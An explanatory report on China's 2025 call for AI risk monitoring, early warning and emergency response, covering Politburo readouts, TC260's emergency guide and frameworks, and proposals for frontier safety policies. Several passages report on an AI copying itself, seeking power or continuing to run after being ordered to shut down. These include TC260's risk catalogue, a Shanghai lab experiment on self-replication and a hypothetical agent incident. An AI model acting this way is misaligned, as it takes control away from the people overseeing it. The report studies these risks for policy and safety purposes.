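# China's call for AI risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems

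## What Xi Jinping called for in April 2025, and its precedents

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, that China should build systems to monitor artificial intelligence, give early warning of its risks and respond to emergencies. The call took up one clause in a long speech about AI, but China's ministries, regulators and standards committees take their direction from such remarks, and several had already begun similar work.

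In Chinese, the clause reads 构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系. Xinhua, the state news agency, translates it as "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" in *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). Xi had just said that AI brings risks as unfamiliar as its opportunities. He then asked officials to understand how the technology is developing and to work faster on laws, policies, norms for its application and ethical guidelines. The same sentence goes on to list the three functions and ends with the purpose of all these measures, which is to make AI safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控).

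Xi spoke at a Politburo "collective study session". Under him, the Politburo has held these sessions roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full meeting, according to the translator's notes to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An outside expert lectures on one policy issue, the members discuss it, and Xi speaks. The expert in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. The sessions also send signals to lower officials and forge consensus among the leaders, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in *Translation* (2018) from Stanford's DigiChina project. Xinhua then publishes an official summary, called the readout. The April 2025 readout is the fullest public account of the session, according to DigiChina's *Forum*,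 so outsiders are interpreting a few hundred carefully chosen words rather than the speech itself.

One of the readout's eight paragraphs is about risk. Elsewhere Xi admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and core technology, and called for self-reliance in high-end chips and basic software. He also wanted AI used across industry, and ended by presenting AI as a global public good that China would help poorer countries use.

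### What the three functions mean

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot, and some users find a way to phrase requests that makes it write working malicious code. Technology monitoring is the continuous observation that would detect this, for instance through a jump in such requests in the company's logs. Early risk warning means alerting people who can still act. The company tells a regulator, which tells other firms that use the same model and the operators of the software under threat. Emergency response follows a prepared plan, in which the company blocks the requests or withdraws the model, reports what happened, fixes the flaw and restores the service.

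Chinese officials already used this vocabulary for floods and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) points to the country's Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Xi's clause matches the middle two. It doesn't mention prevention, although the laws and guidelines in the first half of his sentence could serve that purpose.

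The Chinese word for "system", 体系 (*tixi*), has no plural form, so the original leaves open whether Xi called for one system or several. Xinhua and CSET translate it as "systems", while CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), a translation from a Washington think tank, has a single "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response system". A single system suggests one chain of command from the first sign of a problem to the final repair, whereas three could be run by three different bodies. Xinhua's plural is the closest to an official answer, but a translator's choice of number is weak evidence of how anyone plans to organise the work.

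The other difficulty is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. In CSET's translation of the Chinese standard *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the translator notes that safety concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, while security concerns deliberate abuse or sabotage. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, shows that Chinese usage is broader still: *anquan* can cover anything from extreme risks to the cybersecurity of models and the policing of politically sensitive content. A call to keep AI *anquan* could therefore mean watching for any of these.

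### The bodies responsible for related work

Three organisations were involved repeatedly in events before and after the speech. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of services that are open to the public and could sway opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and writes many of the country's AI safety standards. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issues warnings about cybersecurity threats, which makes it the closest existing model for an AI warning service.

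### Precedents from 2018 to February 2025

The Politburo had held one earlier study session on AI, on 31 October 2018. In DigiChina's translation of the readout, Xi asked for stronger "analysis and prevention of potential risks" and for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable", the same three Chinese adjectives as in 2025. This was a single sentence in a passage about using AI to improve public services, and it included no mechanism for monitoring, warning or response. Sheehan thinks that in those years the phrase had more to do with national security and sovereign control over AI than with technical safety.

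All three functions appeared together three years later, in a document of much lower rank. On 25 September 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI. Under Article 8 of the full text, in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), those who manage AI policy should monitor risks systematically and set up an effective early warning mechanism. Under Article 17, suppliers should prepare emergency mechanisms, monitor their systems and be ready to help others intervene in them. Under Article 3, people should also be able to suspend an AI system at any time. The norms were not binding, and CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that they include no means of enforcement and no punishment. Article 8 is also a provision on ethical risks, a looser category than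 accidents or attacks.

The Party leadership itself took up AI safety in July 2024 at the Third Plenum, which produces a blueprint for economic and social policy about once every five years. Its decision included a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan concludes, mainly from where this clause appears, that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The clause is in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and monitoring and early warning for biological hazards, while a separate section covers content produced by generative AI. The official commentaries only partly support his reading. One explainer focused on jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, did discuss the controllability of large general-purpose models.

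According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the director of China's internet regulator (the CAC), Zhuang Rongwen, promised standards for safety testing and emergency response in an interview on 12 August 2024 about what the plenum's decision meant for cyberspace. (Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that reports on Chinese AI policy in English.) Zhuang mentioned familiar kinds of misuse, such as leaks of personal information, fabricated news and intellectual property violations.

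TC260 went much further on 9 September 2024, when it released version 1.0 of a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures at a CAC event. Among the risks in SAC/TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is a future in which AI obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control away from people. Help for non-experts in making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is another. The committee also set out most of what Xi would ask for seven months later:

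- continuous tracking of vulnerabilities, threats and incidents, with a mechanism through which developers and service providers report and share what they find;
- an emergency response mechanism for AI incidents, with written plans and drills;
- real-time risk monitoring by service providers, who should promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities.

None of this is binding, and the emergency measures are least connected to the most alarming risks. In a closing table of risks and countermeasures, TC260 lists information sharing and emergency response for backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure and broken supply chains. For loss of control, the only technical countermeasure it recommends is emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Those controls would help a power company switch off a faulty system, but they would do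 little about a model that is copying itself elsewhere. Concordia AI likewise found that the technical measures largely lacked provisions for such dangers.

More detailed work was under way before Xi spoke. According to Digital Policy Alert's *consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency response* (2024), TC260 released a draft guide for companies on 18 December 2024 and accepted public comments until the end of the month. In January 2025 it circulated a map of 24 existing and future AI safety standards. The map included plans for a standard on loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

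The most authoritative precedent is the National Emergency Response Plan, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 25 February 2025 to replace a 2005 version. The plan governs how officials deal with disasters of every kind, and those who fail to draw up or rehearse the emergency plans it requires can be held to account. Under its monitoring section, as printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), local governments and departments must monitor a long list of risks for early signs of an emergency and propose warnings and countermeasures. The list includes weather, earthquakes, animal epidemics and unusual movements in finance, and ends with "AI safety" (人工智能安全). Warnings have four levels, from blue (the lowest) to red (the highest).

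The plan includes AI on its list of things to monitor but not on its list of emergencies, which names cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents under accidents. The list of emergencies gives only the main types, so it does not rule AI out. Zhang and colleagues take AI's place on the monitoring list as an indication that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, but the text supports a narrower claim. The plan makes the CAC, under its Party name, the coordinator for the three kinds of cyber incident, so an AI failure that took the form of a hack or a data leak would presumably go to it. The plan does not specify who would take charge of other AI failures, or what would justify a red warning rather than a blue one.

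Three days later, on 28 February, the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. According to Concordia AI, Xi's remarks there placed AI under public security, alongside disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and he favoured preventing harm in advance in all of these fields. By April, every part of the call had already appeared in documents of very different authority. Xi's contribution was to combine monitoring, early warning and emergency response in one instruction about AI alone, at a leadership session devoted to the subject.

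### What the readout leaves out

The April readout lacks the details needed to turn the instruction into a programme. It assigns no agency to build the systems. The CAC is the obvious candidate, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024, with a working group on safety, and Sheehan had described several parts of the Chinese state as competing for leadership on AI governance. The readout also sets no deadline, budget, or thresholds for issuing a warning or starting a response. Xi spoke of unprecedented dangers but gave no examples, so his words could equally describe a system that looks for leaked data and forged news or one that looks for models able to help build weapons or escape human control.

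## How analysts interpreted the session

Most of the commentary in spring 2025 was about chips and growth. The newsletter Sinocism took Xi's remarks on core technology as more bad news for Nvidia, the American chipmaker. About a week after the session, DigiChina published a forum of short responses from specialists. One of them, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, saw the session as a direct reply to American technology controls. The independent researcher Kristy Loke read it as confirmation that China hopes to win through wide adoption of AI rather than a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. A smaller group looked closely at the paragraph on risk and disagreed about whether it was new, which dangers Xi meant and whether regulation would follow.

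### Was the message on risk new?

Concordia AI made the most detailed case that the session marked a change. Its *AI Safety in China #20* ranked the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response among the most detailed treatments of AI safety measures in any high-level Chinese document to that point. The 2018 study session and the 2024 Third Plenum had been much vaguer. The Chinese government had also never before spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, writing for Concordia AI in DigiChina's forum, added that such high-level documents often cover safety in a sentence or two, whereas this one had a whole paragraph on it.

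Wagner and Zhou concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach to AI safety. They pointed to similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 emergency plan.

Helen Toner of CSET found the readout notable for how little had changed. She pointed mainly to what Xi left out. AI had been transformed since 2018, yet he did not mention generative AI, large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or agents, let alone AGI or superintelligence. Toner did not think the leaders were unaware of these developments, since their regulators had been writing rules for generative AI. They seemed not to want to make the newer issues central, at least for an outside audience.

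Toner was judging the whole readout and Concordia AI only one paragraph of it, so their views conflict less than they appear to. In that paragraph, the list of three functions is stronger evidence than the word "unprecedented" because it gives officials something they can build. Xi also applied "unprecedented" to AI's opportunities in the same sentence, so he may have chosen the word partly for parallel phrasing.

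The Party's preparation for these sessions also supports the more cautious reading. An anonymous author in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, writes that Party officials choose the expert and then work with that person until the lecture fits the leader's priorities. One lecturer from 2013 said preparation took more than three months, and there can be as many as three rehearsals. The sessions usually confirm and broadcast views that the leader already holds. If preparations began in January 2025, they started just as the Chinese company DeepSeek was drawing worldwide attention with its R1 model. The author considers DeepSeek the obvious reason for the choice of subject. If so, the risk passage was a secondary part of a meeting about an opportunity.

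### Which risks did Xi mean?

Xi named no technology or scenario, so analysts looked for clues in his choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. In 1986 Zheng co-founded an institute there that Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes as China's first dedicated to AI research, and he later started a national competition for self-driving vehicles. Toner called him an "old-school machine learning researcher" from outside the booming fields, which suggested that the Politburo had no special interest in the latest models. Concordia AI likewise inferred a focus broader than large models, which Zheng had rarely discussed in public.

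Wagner and Zhou still thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that frontier risks were on the agenda. These are the severe dangers of the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. China's existing rules dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, but Wagner and Zhou based their view on increasingly frequent references to extreme dangers by the country's standards bodies and security experts.

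ChinaTalk drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the choice of lecturer. It noted that the only two experts to have briefed the Politburo on AI had both spoken about its risks. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and recalled that technology had caused disasters before. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. Both examples are weak evidence. Many scientists make remarks like Zheng's, and Gao's paper appeared in 2021, after his lecture, so it cannot have been the reason for inviting him.

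Better evidence about Zheng came three months after the session, when he gave a keynote speech on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's main event of its kind. He spoke mostly about the history and future of AI. According to Song and Chen's article *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (2025), published in a Chinese industry newspaper, Zheng divided AI into four stages. The first used rules that experts wrote by hand, and the second used features that people picked out of the data for machines to learn from. The third and current stage is deep learning, in which machines learn from raw data. In the fourth, he said, machines will pursue goals that people set and reach general intelligence.

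Zheng devoted one slide to safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He argued that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The worry is a loop in which each system helps produce a more capable successor, and people have less and less time to understand or correct the result. He also warned that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI thought the slide notable because Zheng had not spoken publicly on frontier safety before.

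The slide undermines the inference that Toner and Concordia AI drew in the spring, since a career in computer vision evidently did not stop Zheng from thinking about general intelligence or loss of control. But it does not show that he raised either subject in April. His lecture is not public, and the readout in CSET's translation records only that he gave it and "put forth suggestions for work". He may have formed his view after April, or chosen the subject for an international audience that also heard the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warn of the same danger. If Party officials shaped the April lecture as closely as they usually do, he might have left out loss of control even if he was already worried about it. The speech therefore makes it only somewhat more likely that the Politburo heard about loss of control.

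A year later, in his keynote speech at the same conference in July 2026, Xi himself used the term, referring to AI's "loss of control" (失控). In a second DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified this as his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. She doubted that it settled what he feared, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It was also not clear to her that China's leaders shared foreign researchers' concern about systems whose aims differ from their makers'. The speech is better evidence of Xi's thinking in 2026 than of what he meant fifteen months earlier.

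The systems officials later built are a more practical test of what Xi meant. If he had frontier risks in mind, regulators should have begun to require tests for dangerous capabilities, with thresholds that trigger a warning. Systems that check only for banned content, leaked data and software flaws would suggest he meant the older, narrower concerns.

### Did China's AI safety association influence the wording?

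ChinaTalk also suggested that Xi's language may have come from documents that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) had circulated in Paris in February 2025. Its author thought the readout resembled these documents more than it resembled earlier government statements. The documents called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

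CnAISDA had made its debut at a side event of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments, companies and researchers. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries began setting up in late 2023. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) pointed out that those institutes had formed an international network without China. The new association gave China a claim to a seat. Its founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. The best-known people associated with it are Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who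 won the Turing Award; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in DigiChina's forum that the study session lent CnAISDA credibility and indicated that the group was gaining real influence. In June, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote more cautiously in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the speech suggested CnAISDA "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking.

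The textual evidence for this is weak. Singer and his co-authors reprint the Paris document in both languages, and the Chinese version has no thresholds. It asks only for early warning (预警) about such systems. Xi used the same word, but it also appears in China's plans for floods and epidemics.

The other supposed borrowing is Xi's description of AI as a public good for humanity, which Singer traced to a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists issued in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk pointed out that the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, because reducing the dangers benefits every country. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a passage about bringing the technology to poorer countries.

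Xue Lan provides a stronger connection. According to Singer and colleagues, he chaired the committee that published the 2021 ethical norms, which already included a call for an early warning mechanism. ChinaTalk reports that he has also lectured to the Politburo three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. Whoever drafted Xi's remarks could have found the ideas in Xue's earlier work without seeing the Paris document. This evidence is also circumstantial, but it suggests that individual advisers influenced the wording more than the two-month-old association did.

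CnAISDA had little capacity to act on the call. Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although several of its members did. ChinaTalk's author called it a "talk shop", and Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. They thought the government probably backed it more for that reason than out of concern about catastrophe.

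CnAISDA's official standing became a little clearer in July 2025, when it organised a plenary on development and safety at the Shanghai conference. This was the first of the event's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's economic planning agency, told the plenary that CnAISDA's members had set it up "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first public confirmation from an official. Later that year, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Singer and his co-authors still found no staff or budget, and described CnAISDA as more of an engagement platform than the supervision system the Third Plenum had asked for.

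CnAISDA's role looked much the same in 2026. On 18 July, during that year's Shanghai conference, it held a closed-door discussion on testing and standards for frontier AI with more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated testing and named misuse, loss of control over long periods, and the erosion of people's own thinking as the three main dangers. The institute, a co-host, describes CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, and mentions no responsibility for monitoring AI, issuing warnings or handling emergencies. CnAISDA's members continue to do the testing. ChinAI reported, for instance, that CAICT launched its own 2026 round of safety evaluations.

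China now has another new body for AI diplomacy besides CnAISDA. In the same week, the government launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding member countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

### Would rules follow?

Singer made the boldest forecast, writing in DigiChina's forum that Xi's concrete directives "signal imminent regulatory action". By June, he and his co-authors said only that such action might be forthcoming. Geopolitechs also expected China to tighten its regulation, but "in the coming years".

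Concordia AI interpreted the speech in two slightly different ways. It wrote in its newsletter that the speech might indicate faster work on safety standards or regulations. In the forum, Wagner and Zhou were more doubtful because the agencies that write China's standards already had detailed work plans, and it was unclear whether a signal from top leaders would speed up their work much.

Earlier study sessions partly support both sides. ChinaTalk notes that a July 2023 session on military governance preceded a purge of nine generals that December. After a 2019 session on blockchain, the industry ministry took until 2021 to issue guidance quoting Xi's remarks on the subject. A similar delay would put the results of the AI session in 2027. The absence of new rules by the end of 2025 would therefore count against Singer's first forecast but would be weak evidence about the slower one.

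Singer's forecast implies new binding requirements within months. If Wagner and Zhou were right to be doubtful, the standards bodies would mostly publish what they had already planned, on about the same schedule, perhaps quoting Xi in the preface. Toner's emphasis on continuity suggests that the leaders would keep speaking about AI in general terms and say little about the newest models.

The publication of a standard after April 2025 is poor evidence that Xi's call caused it. TC260 had released its draft guide to emergency response four months before Xi spoke, and would probably have finished it anyway. Stronger evidence would be a rule that wasn't in any earlier plan, a voluntary standard that became compulsory, or a public body with new authority to issue warnings about AI.

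## The emergency response guide and related measures of late 2025

On 22 September 2025, five months after Xi's speech, TC260 published a written procedure for AI emergencies. It is a practice guide for providers of generative AI services, the companies that run chatbots, image generators and similar products. The committee had released version 2.0 of its catalogue of AI risks a week earlier, and the CAC had just issued binding rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. In October the national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Nearly all the new duties on companies came from the CAC's reporting rules, which cover computer networks in general.

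### How the guide works

TC260 divides emergency response into four stages, which Concordia AI summarised in issue 23 of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In the preparation stage, a provider sets up an incident response team, writes plans, trains staff and holds drills. Digital Policy Alert's *China* lists further technical tasks, such as keeping libraries of sensitive keywords and a knowledge base of known risks.

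In the next stage, monitoring and early warning, software monitors the model's inputs, outputs and parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), along with traffic through the system, and raises an alarm when it detects a possible problem. In the response stage, the team classifies the incident, starts the matching plan and contains the damage, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model. It also investigates the cause and tests the service before reopening it. Afterwards, the provider reviews the incident and updates its plans and training.

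Concordia AI describes three types of incident. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, including hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and "poisoning", in which someone plants corrupted examples in a model's training data. Cyberattacks include tampering with the model itself and flooding a service with requests until it fails.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) and Zhang and colleagues both count ten categories rather than three. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), TC260 took its classification from an existing national standard on cybersecurity incidents and names the three types "among others", which probably explains the difference. The official form for reporting cyber incidents draws on the same standard. It has boxes for equipment failures,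 breaches of operating rules, abnormal incidents and "other", according to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a briefing from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

The response team assigns each incident one of four severity levels based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business losses and the harm to society. Providers should report incidents at Level 3 and above to the authorities immediately, while Level 4 incidents go through routine reporting.

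The CAC's binding rules, in force since 1 November 2025, also have four levels, but with numerical thresholds. The table compares two of these thresholds, as given in Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*, with the guide's examples.

| Level | Example in the guide | People whose data leaked (binding rules) | Direct economic loss (binding rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
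| 1, especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security | 100 million or more | 100 million yuan or more |
| 2, major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data | 10 million or more | 20 million yuan or more |
| 3, significant | | 1 million or more | 5 million yuan or more |
| 4, general | | Fewer than 1 million | Less than 5 million yuan |

The guide is advisory. A later draft from the same series, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), describes practice guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer guidance on applying them. But providers can't ignore emergency response, because the Cybersecurity Law, as JETRO explains, requires network operators to have an emergency plan, use it when an incident occurs and report the incident.

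### A data leak, step by step

Suppose a private company runs a popular chatbot. At nine one morning, its monitoring software detects an unusual flow of data out of a server. Engineers find that an intruder has copied 12 million identifiable users' conversations, many about illness or debt.

The response team records a data incident. The data is sensitive and the potential harm to users is serious, so the case matches TC260's example of a Level 2 incident. It also passes the binding rules' threshold of 10 million people. The team cuts off the intruder's access and suspends the chatbot if it can't be sure the rest of the system is safe.

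The company has until one in the afternoon to tell the provincial cyberspace office, because the binding rules give most operators four hours from discovery. The provincial office then has one hour to tell the CAC. An operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, would have had only one hour to report and would have reported to different authorities. The company's first report must identify the affected system, describe the incident and its level, and explain what the company has done so far. An analysis of the cause can follow. The company can report through a hotline, 12387, or through several online channels, some of them run by CNCERT. The company must also tell the police, since the intruder has probably committed a crime.

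The company must also notify users under the Personal Information Protection Law, unless its countermeasures effectively prevent harm, which is hard to argue once an intruder has the data. The chatbot reopens after engineers repair and test the system. Within 30 days of closing the case, the company sends the authorities a final report on causes, damage, responsibility and lessons. Under the guide, it should also use those lessons to revise its plans and drills.

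The penalties give companies a reason to take the voluntary guide seriously. Since January 2026, an operator that neglects its security duties and suffers a large-scale leak has faced a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000), according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, notes that fines under the personal information law can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover. Late or false reports that lead to serious harm bring heavier punishment. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. A company that had prepared as TC260 recommends would find it easier to prove that it met these conditions.

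A leak affecting 200,000 people would probably count as Level 4, which the binding rules exempt from reporting. The company would still have obligations under the personal information law.

### Two cases that fit badly

The procedure suits a data leak because the company can count the damage and stop the leak by shutting down a server. But the same company might find in its logs that the chatbot has spent three weeks giving one user competent help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

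The nearest category is harmful content. TC260 already includes hacking techniques there, so biological advice could plausibly fit too. Severity is harder to judge. Nobody is ill, no service has failed and the company has lost no money, so based on the damage so far this is a Level 4 incident, the lowest level. It could be Level 1, the highest, if the team counts damage that might follow, since TC260's example for that level involves a threat to national security. The team would have little guidance on which to choose.

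The binding rules may not apply at all when a chatbot gives dangerous advice while working normally, because it has arguably harmed no network. The CAC defines a cybersecurity incident as one that harms networks, information systems, or their data and applications, and has a negative effect on the country, society or economy, according to its answers to reporters in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025). California's law on frontier AI, which Zhang and colleagues compare with China's rules, instead requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

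Containment would also be incomplete, because the company could block the user and suspend the chatbot but couldn't take back what the user had learned. The urgent work would fall to the police and health officials.

A different problem is that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, could copy itself to another machine and keep running after a company orders it to shut down. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have studied a milder version of this behaviour. In an experiment summarised by Concordia AI, they tested whether agents would try to copy themselves when demand surged or their computing resources were cut. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". This makes the scenario reasonable to plan for, but it doesn't show that agents are escaping from real companies, because the researchers designed the situations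 to encourage copying.

Such an agent might break into other systems, which would look like a cyberattack without an outside attacker. A company could also classify the incident as "abnormal" or "other" on the official form. Having a plan matters more than finding a category, however, and the usual remedies of suspending or retraining a model depend on the company still controlling it.

Concordia AI similarly found that the guide mostly covers known, near-term risks, with brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse. In partial defence of the guide, it argued that classifying incidents and rehearsing responses builds capacity that China could later apply to frontier risks. This is persuasive for response teams, drills and reporting channels, which a company would need in any AI emergency, but less so for the severity levels and containment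 methods, which TC260 would have to rewrite.

Concordia AI also thought incident response could become a subject of international cooperation. China has since taken the topic to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In August 2026, China's industry ministry was one of the contributors to the ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), a draft of international guidelines for managing security incidents in generative AI.

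### Framework 2.0

The dangers missing from the guide appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 released on 15 September 2025. CNCERT organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

Version 1.0 had already described an AI that copies itself and seeks power. In version 2.0, as Zhang and colleagues note, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of governance and called for more agreement on tackling the danger together. It also warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In this second sense, people lose control over who obtains the dangerous knowledge that models absorb in training, even if the models follow every instruction.

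The countermeasures became more practical too. Geopolitechs lists kill switches, shared risk databases, and ways to restore an earlier version of a model. It compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

TC260 also introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards.

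These risk levels describe what could go wrong and help people choose precautions in advance, whereas the four levels in the emergency guide describe incidents that have already happened and determine how urgently people must act. A diagnostic system used in hundreds of hospitals might be a major risk before it has harmed anyone. A simple shopping assistant might be a low risk and still cause a Level 1 incident by leaking the data of 100 million customers.

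Early warning belongs between the two. Before anyone misused a model, a regulator would need to know that its risk had risen, perhaps because a new version was much better at biology. The intelligence criterion could capture such a change, but only with a test and a cut-off score. TC260 was still recruiting experts to help write a standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

Framework 2.0 is a technical document and is not legally binding. Geopolitechs sees this as deliberate because the CAC has been in no hurry to issue more binding law since its rules on generative AI, and instead exerts influence through TC260's yearly updates.

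### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* translates the new Article 20 as saying that the state shall "strengthen risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision" for AI. The same sentence commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power.

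According to JETRO, this was the first time a Chinese law had set out principles for AI safety and development. The article commits only the state and, as JETRO and Concordia AI both conclude, puts no new duties on companies. It belongs to a chapter on government support for cybersecurity. It does not assign the monitoring to any agency, and it leaves out early warning and emergency response.

The article's history offers some evidence of a change after April 2025. The CAC proposed amending the law in 2022, but the AI article came later, after the legislature's first review of the bill. Lawmakers, local governments and members of the public had asked for a response to AI's rapid development, according to the review committee's report in Geopolitechs' translation. Xi's call may have encouraged them, though the committee doesn't mention it. The reporting rules bind companies, but their connection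 to the speech is weaker because the CAC had already published a draft in 2023.

### Could frontier safety policies supply the missing warning?

In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, first published in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect the most serious dangers earlier. They define a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They argue that China's emergency response system is a good foundation, but that its first two phases, prevention and monitoring, need technical content for AI.

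The paper suggests the frontier safety policy, in which a developer names dangerous abilities in advance, sets a threshold for each, commits to testing for them and decides which safeguards will apply if a model crosses the threshold. Writing the policy is part of prevention. Repeating the tests is a form of monitoring, which the paper compares to watching seismic activity for signs of an earthquake.

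In the pathogen case, the company would have tested the model's knowledge of dangerous biology before release. It might also have compared how well novices performed with and without the model's help. A large improvement would have crossed the threshold, so the company would have learned of the danger from a test instead of from three weeks of logs. It would then have had to add filters, restrict access or delay the release.

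Some parts of an AI risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response system already exist in China. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. In November CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, reported on tests of 15 models that write code and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often amateurs could use them to produce complete attack code.

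Zhang and colleagues would make such tests compulsory through the CAC's existing registration system. Under a national standard from April 2025, providers document their training data and monitoring plans and then check the model for 31 risks, including banned content, discrimination and unreliability. Zhang and colleagues would also require providers to document a frontier safety policy and test for catastrophic risks. They found a precedent in a February 2024 version of the requirements, in which TC260 told developers to pay attention to AI that could copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

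The proposal depends on good tests. It acknowledges that developers can test only for dangers they have anticipated, and that a badly chosen threshold gives little protection. A test that misses a danger could even do harm, because a reassuring result might lead a company to relax other safeguards.

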